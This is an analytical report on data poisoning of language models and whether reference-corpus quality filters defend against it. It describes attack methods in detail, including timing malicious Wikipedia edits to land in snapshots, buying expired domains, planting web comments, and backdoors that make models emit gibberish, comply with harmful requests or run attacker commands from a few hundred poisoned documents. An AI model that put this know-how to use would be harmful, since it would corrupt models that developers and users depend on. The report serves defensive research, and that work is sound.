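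Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain why installing a backdoor can take so few poisoned examples. Consider a spam filter that learns a weight for each word. If no honest email contains the string "zq7", honest email gives the filter no information about what that weight should be. An attacker can set the weight by adding enough spam that contains "zq7" and is labeled "not spam". The filter still works on ordinary email, so it passes tests on clean data. For simple classifiers of this kind, Manoj and Blum prove that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however large the clean dataset is, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small.

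Under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is provably nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples. Filtering is therefore a sensible way to defend a model if the filter can recognise poison.

Trusted examples of the trigger would help far more than general trusted text. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a defender with full access to a model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. If the attacker installed the backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples, the defender can learn to recognise the trigger by repeating the attacker's training procedure. But Kaneko notes that access to the model doesn't provide such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by choosing a rare trigger. A reference corpus of encyclopedia articles or forum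 answers would normally contain no examples of the trigger.

### Three premises for a defence

The theorems therefore don't show that filtering by likeness to a reference corpus protects a language model. The case for protection has to rest on three premises about actual corpora, filters and attacks:

1. The reference corpus is clean.
2. Poison scores lower than the text the developer wants, even when an attacker writes it for the filter.
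3. The poison that gets through is too little to matter.

If the first premise held, an attacker could not plant text in the reference corpus to change what the classifier scores highly. Developers could also train on the corpus itself, as many do with Wikipedia, without adding poison. But even if the corpus were clean, an attacker could still imitate it elsewhere on the web.

If the second premise also held, filtering would lower the poisoned share of the training data. The argument would still need the third premise, because an attacker could offset the filtering by publishing more poisoned data.

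If all three premises held, the attack would fail because of the filter. If only the third held, perhaps because attackers couldn't publish enough text, models would still be safe, but not because of the reference corpus.

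## Whether the reference corpora are themselves clean

In semi-verified learning, somebody knows that each verified data point is genuine. Developers instead trust a whole reference corpus because of how people produced it, without checking each document, and some ways of producing text involve much more checking than others. The first premise requires that strangers couldn't easily plant text in the corpus. It doesn't require every statement to be true, since an honest mistake in an encyclopedia rarely helps an attacker.

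### Wikipedia snapshots

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with few exceptions, anyone can edit a Wikipedia article and the edit appears without prior review. Volunteers review edits afterwards and usually reverse vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be there when somebody copies the page. But developers normally use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes for download. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor removes it an hour later.

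In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5 percent of articles into a snapshot of English Wikipedia. Making the snapshot took nearly a day and followed a regular order, so they could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of edit records, in which roughly a third of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

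Carlini and colleagues derived these figures from records, without making any edits. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, which would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia. A smaller attack is more plausible. If each edit had a 6.5 percent chance of success, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits. That many bad edits in a day would probably attract attention, but an attacker targeting only a few articles could try each one repeatedly.

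Carlini and colleagues told the Wikimedia Foundation about the weakness and suggested two remedies. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 percent of them from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, the Foundation could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the bad edits that editors eventually catch, they reverse about 50 percent within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth of its current level. Neither remedy works against an edit that nobody notices.

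In January 2026 the Foundation decided to publish a new set of export files beside the old ones and to release both monthly instead of twice a month, apparently for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) recommends the new files because they are more stable and doesn't mention poisoning. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), the new files come with cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. A developer can use them to confirm that a download matches the published file, but not that the articles were clean when the Foundation exported them. The 6.5 percent estimate is for the old system, and the new one may expose more or fewer articles to poisoning.

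### Edits that stay

An attacker doesn't need careful timing if editors accept the edit. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a London communications firm had paid for changes to the Wikipedia pages of prominent clients. The Bureau identified 26 accounts controlled by one person. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes one of its researchers saying that small edits are credible because people hardly notice them. According to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, editors reversed the changes to the page of one client, an agricultural organisation, after the violations came to light. Any snapshot taken between the edits and their reversal still contains the paid version.

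This is close to belief manipulation, although the firm's clients presumably cared mainly about human readers. Removing criticism from an article also leaves no false sentence for a fact-checker to find.

Language models have made it easier to add text to Wikipedia in bulk. In 2024, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* reported that two detectors flagged over 5 percent of newly created English articles as machine-written, at settings that flagged 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5. The machine-written share of the whole encyclopedia is smaller because most articles are older. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2026) estimates an effect of about 1 percent in certain categories.

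Some smaller Wikipedia editions depend much more on automation. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that software generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and that one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Most of this text is harmless, but it weakens the assumption that a person wrote and checked each article.

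On Korean Wikipedia, a few well-meaning editors added text faster than others could review it. Song and colleagues studied WikiVault, a language-model tool that editors there built and used mainly to translate English articles. In its first ten months, just 55 people used the tool to produce 11.1 percent of new articles and 27.0 percent of added content. Other editors organised extra reviews, and the community eventually limited the tool's use. Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include, so a slant in an English article could presumably carry over too.

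English Wikipedia has been stricter. It allows language models only under narrow conditions, and editors can quickly delete machine-written pages that nobody has reviewed. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that in March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist still wrote several articles.

### Votes, links and expired domains

For WebText, one of GPT-3's reference corpora, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", roughly the number of votes for a post minus the votes against it. A post could reach that threshold because a few people found the link interesting, funny or useful, even if nobody had checked the page's claims. One person with several accounts could also supply all three votes.

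The ELI5 answers in DCLM's reference corpus have similar protection because Li and colleagues used high-scoring posts. But the forum's readers come for simple explanations of things they don't understand, so they can judge whether an answer is clear much more easily than whether it is right.

Another weakness of votes for a link is that the page can change after people have voted. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, so anyone who downloads one has to fetch the pictures from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, a new owner can buy it and serve different pictures. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets.

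The team bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download program can check them. Checking the hashes stops the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three newer datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined had no hashes.

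These measurements cover images, but the same problem would affect a developer who rebuilt a text corpus from an old list of links. Legitimate web pages also change often, so hash checks would probably reject even more of them. A developer who collects new links instead will gather more machine-written text. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of a sample of English-language web pages as of July 2026.

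LLaMA's reference corpus consisted of pages that Wikipedia cites. Anyone who adds a citation to a Wikipedia article can therefore nominate a page for a corpus of this kind. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited sites in the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian claims. A developer who collected all cited pages would have treated the pages from those sites as examples of good text.

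### Books, chat answers and graded pages

Books usually pass through an editor and a publisher, and nobody can alter a copy that a developer has already stored. That makes an old, fixed collection of books hard to attack. But it isn't uniformly accurate, since it may include fiction, outdated science and self-published work. Outsiders also can't always inspect it. For example, OpenAI didn't list the books it used for GPT-3.

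Strangers can't edit the published OpenHermes 2.5 file, but people did not check its GPT-4 answers one by one. GPT-4's mistakes therefore remain in it, as would the effects of any successful attack on GPT-4's own training data. The WildChat conversations in Olmo's reference corpus are easier to poison, because a user who knew that researchers were collecting them could have typed in poisoned text and asked ChatGPT to repeat it.

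FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 graded examples are ordinary web pages, so an attacker could have written some of them. Any particular page is very unlikely to have been sampled, because the web pool contains billions. If an attacker's page was sampled, protection depends on the grade Llama 3 gave it, and Llama 3 was itself trained partly on pages that Llama 2 had helped to select from unchecked web text.

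### What a contaminated reference does

Planted text in a reference corpus can do harm in two ways. The simpler is through training, since developers often train on the corpus itself, sometimes giving it extra weight. GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times on average and on its filtered Common Crawl text 0.44 times, so a sentence planted in Wikipedia would have had nearly eight times the exposure of one in the Common Crawl text. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in the dataset behind Olmo 3, as Graf and colleagues point out, but attacks that need a few hundred documents could still fit within it. Multilingual datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that many of the smaller editions were also easier to poison.

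Planted text can also raise the scores of similar pages elsewhere on the web. Xie and colleagues did not measure this for DSIR, so the figures here are a new calculation from their formula. Suppose the reference corpus yields one billion words and word pairs, spread evenly over DSIR's 10,000 buckets, so that each bucket has 100,000 items. If an attacker plants 10,000 copies of one word pair, its bucket grows to 110,000 items. The ratio for that bucket rises by about 10 percent, which adds log(1.1), or 0.095, to a page's log weight each time the pair occurs.

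That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of DSIR's random noise. The two words also become more common individually in the reference corpus, so the full effect could be up to three times as large. A page that repeated the phrase 20 times would gain more, but so would ordinary pages containing other words from the same buckets. With only 100 planted copies, the gain from the pair would be about 0.001 per occurrence.

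DSIR resists this kind of contamination because its features are so coarse. With more buckets, fewer genuine items share a bucket with the planted phrase, and the same 10,000 copies have a much larger effect:

| Number of buckets | Items per bucket before | Items in the phrase's bucket after | Added log weight per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 11,000 | 2.4 |
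| 100 million | 10 | 10,010 | 6.9 |

Finer features would therefore let an attacker change scores with less planted text, and a developer who switched to them would need a cleaner reference corpus.

A fastText classifier averages over the whole page, so a single occurrence of a planted word would need a weight of about 2,200 to lift a 500-word page from a score of 0.5 to 0.9. Training would almost certainly produce far smaller weights. Planting whole documents that resemble each other is more dangerous. Suppose 200 of DCLM's 200,000 positive examples followed an attacker's template, and one web page in a million did too. Such pages would be 1,000 times as common among the positive examples as on the web, and an ideal classifier would score them at 0.999.

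An attacker would find it hard to get 200 documents into that sample if developers drew it at random from a large corpus. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, so a random sample of 200,000 would include only about seven of 250 poisoned ones. A model trained on all of Wikipedia would be trained on all 250, so direct training is probably the greater danger for a corpus of this size.

### How far developers can trust them

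These corpora still have advantages that most pages in the web pool lack. Wikipedia's many readers can correct it, and its public edit history helped investigators connect the 26 accounts. Edits made with WikiVault carry a tag, so a developer could leave them out.

Developers can also freeze a reference corpus. A classifier that learns general features of good text doesn't need this month's articles, so it could use a Wikipedia snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An attacker can no longer change that snapshot, and the public edit history shows which edits in it were later reversed. The developer could remove those edits before using the snapshot, and use a newer one only where the model needs recent facts.

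These corpora are also small enough to check carefully. Reading 200,000 positive examples at five minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford that, and a language model could do a first pass much more cheaply. Readers would catch spam, garbled text and obvious falsehoods, but might miss a subtle slant or an unfamiliar trigger.

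The first premise is most plausible for a fixed collection of published books and for an old Wikipedia snapshot with any edits that were later reversed removed. A fresh Wikipedia snapshot is mostly clean, but developers can't assume every article is, especially in editions with few editors. OpenHermes is probably free of text planted by outsiders, though its accuracy depends on GPT-4. For ELI5, WildChat and pages linked from Reddit, developers can reasonably assume only that most contributors were honest, because strangers supplied the text and nobody verified it. The premise is weakest for web pages graded by a model, because a well-organised page with a planted claim can still get a high grade.

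## Whether poisoned text scores lower than clean text

The second premise is that poisoned text scores lower than the text the developer wants, even when an attacker writes it to pass the filter. Pipelines remove most text, both clean and poisoned, so the test is whether they keep a smaller share of the poisoned text than of similar clean text.

### Poison made by optimisation

In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), a quality classifier caught every poisoned document. The paper tests a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner plants text that teaches the model a secret, which is to give a particular random reply to a particular string of random tokens. This is in effect a harmless backdoor. The planted documents don't contain the secret, so a developer can't remove them by searching for it.

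Every piece of training text pushes a model's parameters in some direction, given by its *gradient*. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the gradient of the secret and then searched for other text with nearly the same gradient. They did this by maximising

cos(gradient of the secret, gradient of the planted text),

which equals 1 when the two directions are identical. Training on the planted text then changes the model in much the same way as training on the secret would. But nothing in this formula rewards grammar or meaning. The search picks each token only for its effect on the gradient, and the result is nonsense. One planted document opens with "In leveledbecca, firewood" and carries on in the same way.

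The team ran one of Nvidia's quality classifiers on these documents, and it rated all of them as low quality. Nvidia's published test results suggest that a developer could discard documents with that rating without losing many good pages. The classifier rated about 18 percent of 7,128 ordinary web samples as low quality, but only 3 percent of the samples that people had rated medium or high. The samples came from the classifier's training data, so it probably makes more mistakes on new pages.

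This is good evidence only about careless attackers, because Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the documents look natural. They acknowledge that the poison is easy to filter out.

The classifier also doesn't use a reference corpus. Its training data was 22,828 web samples that people had graded for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and grammar, so it included bad writing labelled as bad. A classifier trained on a reference corpus would be less reliable here, because nonsense of this kind is rare both in the corpus and on the web.

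### A poisoning service and two crawler traps

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested filters on output from tools that people already use against crawlers. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies website owners with faulty text and code. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code. They also generated pages with two crawler traps, Iocaine and Nepenthes. Iocaine's pages contain titles, metadata, strings of words and links, but no article. Nepenthes uses a Markov chain, which chooses each word from those that followed the preceding words in a sample text, so its sentences are plausible for a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole.

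Three people first read 322 documents from Poison Fountain to check that its output was actually wrong. They looked for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming functions, and found at least one such defect in 68 percent of the documents. One news report, for example, describes a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that doesn't exist. The readers found no defect in the rest, so not all of the service's output is poisoned.

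Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then reproduced four public curation pipelines, three for text and one for code. Of the text pipelines, only DCLM's includes a classifier trained on a reference corpus, while FineWeb and C4 rely on rules. For comparison, the team also ran genuine text, including manuals and guides from seven open-source software projects, through each pipeline.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
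|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's pipeline kept about one of the 968 Poison Fountain texts and about four of the 2,000 genuine documentation pages. These counts are too small to show that it separates poisoned text from genuine documentation. It kept a larger share of the FineWeb pages, but still only 1.2 percent.

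Raw Common Crawl pages as a whole are a poor comparison because only 28 percent are in English, and the pipelines drop the rest. Among raw pages that passed language identification, FineWeb kept 33.2 percent and C4 kept 46.8 percent. FineWeb therefore removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English pages, while C4 removed a slightly smaller share.

### What DCLM's classifier made of the same text

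But when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues skipped the rules and scored the text directly with DCLM's classifier, 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the crawl. If one page in 1,000 were poisoned and this classifier were the only filter, nearly four in 1,000 of the pages it kept would be poisoned.

The choice of reference corpus probably explains much of this, because DCLM's classifier learned from instructions, questions and answers. Poison Fountain mostly produces imitation technical documentation, which made up 41 of the 50 texts the team sampled. A confident explanation of how to use software reads much like a chatbot's answer, even when the explanation is wrong.

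The comparison with average English pages is therefore a slightly unfair test of the classifier. Genuine documentation might score as high as the fake kind, which would mean the classifier favours the genre rather than the poison. But the second premise holds only if the fake documentation scores lower, and these results provide no evidence that it does.

Poison Fountain's text didn't score worse on other measures either. Its average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier was 1.21 out of 5, slightly above the 1.14 for pages from FineWeb. Both averages are far below the usual threshold of 3, so most pages of either kind would fail. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that ranks text by predictability would also place it higher.

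The full DCLM pipeline kept almost none of Poison Fountain's text, mostly because of a formatting rule that it applies before its classifier. The rule is meant to catch pages full of numbers and symbols, and it accounted for 97.2 percent of all removals of Poison Fountain's text. It also removes genuine technical documentation, which naturally contains many numbers and symbols. FineWeb's pipeline, which has the same rule, kept 1.6 percent of Poison Fountain's imitation documentation and only 0.3 percent of real documentation.

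This protection is accidental, and developers have good reasons to give it up. Reflection, for example, wrote separate filters for technical text because the usual rules removed most of it. A developer who relaxed the formatting rule for the same reason, but kept DCLM's classifier, would rely on a filter that gives fake documentation high scores.

Even more oddly, the classifier put 89.7 percent of Iocaine's pages above the threshold, although they contain no article. In the full pipeline, none of Iocaine's pages reached the classifier, because language identification removed 93.9 percent of them and the formatting rules removed the rest. The classifier's training examples presumably included little text of this sort, so its scores may be close to arbitrary.

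DCLM's classifier did better on another Markov-chain trap, built by a blogger. Common Crawl had archived 55 distinct pages from it, of which FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1 percent and C4's kept 63.6 percent. The pages passed every formatting rule, and only near-duplicate removal and DCLM's classifier rejected any of them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built a version of this trap with text generated from nineteenth-century scientific prose. FineWeb kept 91.9 percent of that version's pages, while DCLM's classifier rejected them all. That result may not carry over to traps based on other kinds of text.

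The classifier rejected most of the Nepenthes pages that reached it, but it rejected about the same share of genuine pages from the crawl. This makes sense because Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, which copies which words follow which, so most of the word pairs fastText uses are normal even when the sentences are meaningless.

### Known attacks beside their clean originals

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train models on Poison Fountain's output, so they don't know whether it would do any damage. They also tested data from three published attacks in order to include poison with a proven effect. One adds a rare trigger word to film reviews so that a model misclassifies them. Another, TrojanPuzzle, trains a programming assistant to suggest insecure code. The third, SUDO, makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger.

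Each poisoned document in these collections has a clean original, so the team could compare retention rates for nearly identical texts. This is a fairer test than comparing fake documentation with average web pages, because the two texts in each pair share a genre and subject.

| Attack | Pairs | Change in retention, individual filters | Change in retention, full pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a trigger word | 445 | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
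| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 points | −5.9 to +6.4 |

A negative number means the filters kept less of the poison than of the clean text. The largest difference was 6.4 points, in favour of the poison. SUDO replaces a chatbot's short refusals with full answers, and some formatting rules are more likely to keep longer text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the two versions almost equally, averaging 0.93 for the harmful answers and 0.95 for the refusals.

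The trigger word in the film reviews lowered retention in one case, by 3.4 points, but the whole effect came from a perplexity filter that none of the three text pipelines uses. A single odd word makes a short review less predictable, but it would presumably matter less on a long page.

The poisoned film reviews were designed to attack a model that sorts reviews, and SUDO was designed to attack the data that developers use to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. To use either attack on pretraining data, an attacker would have to publish similar text on web pages and get it through the rest of the pipeline. Still, the paired comparison shows that text can contain a working backdoor without its score changing much.

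### Comments on other people's pages

A planted comment doesn't need a good score of its own, because the pipeline scores the page as a whole. For the *Olmo 3* pipeline, Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13 percent of attempts succeed. They multiplied the chances of passing each of five stages, given that the comment had passed the one before.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all attempts remaining |
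|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the formatting and address rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Most attempts to plant text fail because the page has no comments. The last three stages together keep 5.5 percent of the pages. The quality filter, the only stage that uses the reference corpus, is the most lenient of the three curation filters and keeps nearly half of the pages that reach it. A further check for duplicate documents removed none of the planted text.

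One reason is that the Olmo developers set very low thresholds for some topics. In one of Graf and colleagues' examples, a planted comment says that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality score was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the threshold for that topic was about 0.00001. If the classifier were ideal and had learned from equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a score of 0.003 would mean that such a page was over 300 times as probable on the web as in the reference corpus. Text can therefore pass this filter without resembling the reference corpus.

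Graf and colleagues also ran pages with the original comments through the same filters to test whether the poison itself made a difference. Of these pages, 7.2 percent survived, compared with 5.5 percent of those with planted comments. The difference was not significant. If it were real, filtering would reduce the poisoned share of comment pages by about a quarter, for example from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 1,300.

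We would expect these similar rates if the rest of the page determines the score. A classifier that better recognises good pages wouldn't necessarily help, because the page around the comment may well be good.

The estimates come from a single pipeline. Site owners who block automated comments would lower the overall figure of 0.13 percent but wouldn't change the comparison between planted and original comments, which is the part relevant to the second premise.

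### Attackers who know the filter

The second premise also has to hold against an attacker who adapts. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments to improve their chances of survival. The comments made false scientific or medical claims, defamed public figures, or were meant to confuse a model about who had made it. Their survival rate did not rise significantly over successive rounds.

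This is mildly encouraging for defenders, but it probably reflects the limits of comments more than the strength of the filter. If a comment barely affects the page's score, better wording can't improve the score much either. Most attempts also fail for reasons unrelated to wording, such as the page's language or lack of a comment section. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by using public information about a pipeline in other ways.

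An attacker who writes a whole page controls everything the classifier scores. The evidence on this case is indirect but less encouraging. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that generic Wikipedia-style rewriting got only a small share of low-scoring pages past the threshold, but an attacker who could see the scores would presumably do better. Poison Fountain's text scored well with DCLM's classifier even though most of it simply takes the form of documentation.

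Detectors built to find poison have run into the same problem. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on removing poisoned examples from training data, describes the central difficulty as an attacker's ability to "optimize away the features on which a detector relies". It cites several attacks that defeated such detectors by making poisoned examples harder to tell from clean ones, without making them less effective. Quality classifiers weren't built to find poison, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

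An adaptive attacker can change the poison only in ways that keep it working, and some attacks allow few such changes. A backdoor that makes a model produce random characters needs documents that contain them. The documents in *Winter Soldier* work because of their exact tokens, and making them read naturally might weaken them. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such poison harder to spot, but haven't shown that it would remain effective. Belief manipulation is much easier to adapt because the attacker can state the same claim in almost any style.

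### Unnatural text, fluent falsehoods and code

The second premise is most plausible for unnatural text, though developers shouldn't rely on a reference-corpus classifier to catch it. A classifier trained on examples that people graded as bad, as in *Winter Soldier*, did better, and so did a language model that reads the words in order. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues extracted the text of Nepenthes pages and measured its perplexity with a small language model, only about 1 percent of the pages passed. CCNet's filter also measures perplexity, using a model trained on Wikipedia, so a reference corpus may be more useful for training such a model than for training a word-counting classifier.

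Fluent false text mostly doesn't score lower than clean text, because the scores reward clear explanations and familiar formats, and a false page can have both. Partisan writing also passes quality filters in large amounts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, all taken from the FineWeb datasets after filtering. Many of these articles are presumably accurate, and the number doesn't show what share the filters removed. FineWeb also relies on rules rather than a reference corpus. Still, the collection offers little support for the idea that ordinary quality filtering keeps out professionally written propaganda.

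Tools for finding unusual text don't necessarily catch fluent poison either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three such detectors, along with a language model that judges the quality of each example. The poison was ordinary-looking questions and answers, planted in data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training. Most versions of the detectors found no poison. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would be perfect, and missed more than half of the poisoned examples. Finding poison among billions of varied web pages is probably harder than finding it in a small dataset on one subject.

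The results for code are at least as bad. The StarCoder2 pipeline, which prepares source code for training, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of real code from GitHub. Of the code samples that people checked, 66.5 percent were defective before filtering, as were 65.2 percent of those that passed the filter. The poisoned code even looked better than real code on some surface signs. Only 3.0 percent of it referred to a software library that the checks couldn't find, compared with 10.0 percent of the code in The Stack, a widely used collection of real code.

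StarCoder2's pipeline uses no reference corpus. It removes near-copies, automatically generated files and files with an odd layout. A word-counting classifier trained on good code might not catch poisoned code much better. In one of Poison Fountain's samples, the program stores an empty value when it has data and tries to store the data when there is none. Swapping two instructions would correct it and leave almost all the words and word pairs unchanged.

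Attackers can also make a program insecure while it still works normally. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes an attack that replaces safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job. The description beside the code stays the same or changes only slightly. The paper calls detecting such samples "an open challenge".

Malicious programming advice appears to have already reached commercial models. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to trade cryptocurrency and received one that sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent address. He lost about $2,500. The scammers had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. To test how often this happens, *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) turned known scam pages into ordinary programming requests and gave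 them to four commercial models. The models included a malicious web address in 4.24 percent of their answers.

Seven newer models did so in 12.9 to 47.3 percent of their answers to a harder set of 1,377 requests. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Chen, Saba and colleagues chose requests on which all four earlier models had failed. They infer that scam pages had contaminated the models' training data, which is reasonable, especially as they excluded answers based on web searches. But the companies' filters are private, so outsiders can't tell whether those filters scored the scammers' documentation highly or never checked it for quality.

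## How much poison must get through to change a model

Filters let some fluent poison through, so the defence also depends on its third premise, that the amount is too small to matter. Training on more clean text dilutes the poison, which helps if an attack requires a certain share of the training data but not if it requires a certain number of documents.

### From a share to a number

Researchers at first stated the requirement as a share of the training data. In 2024 Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual later training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger, repeated private instructions, and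 favoured the attacker's chosen products and false facts. The fourth attack, a backdoor for switching off refusals, did not make the models measurably less safe. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that it may take more examples to learn. The gibberish backdoor clearly survived at 0.001 percent of tokens, but not at 0.0001 percent.

To poison 0.1 percent of a full-sized training run such as *Olmo 3*'s, with its budget of about six trillion tokens, an attacker would have to supply six billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in its pool. Large training sets would therefore be fairly safe if an attack's success depended on the share of poisoned text. But the experiments could not show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because all of these models trained on the same amount of text.

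In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying model size and the amount of training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and some of the smaller ones on half or twice that. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination three times.

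The backdoor was again the one that makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the team compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

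The older results fit this fairly well. In the 2024 experiments, the threshold lay between 0.0001 percent (100,000 tokens) and 0.001 percent (a million tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it lay between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens.

Manoj and Blum's result for simple classifiers suggests why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't correct the association. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison in more training data.

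They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was 0.1 to 5 percent poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

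The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49 percent of the data. It commonly took hold from about 1,000 examples.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training, or whether complicated behaviours need more documents. In a small test, they trained the German-switching model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of a backdoor might not include anything similar.

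In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both questions with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor had no effect at any model size.

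With 0.1 percent of tokens poisoned, the backdoor survived three later stages of clean training. The team gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. The other trigger reached only 10.5 percent on the largest model. When its poison was cut to 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with none when the trigger was absent. That result comes from a single run, and another run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8 percent, so the smallest effects are noisy.

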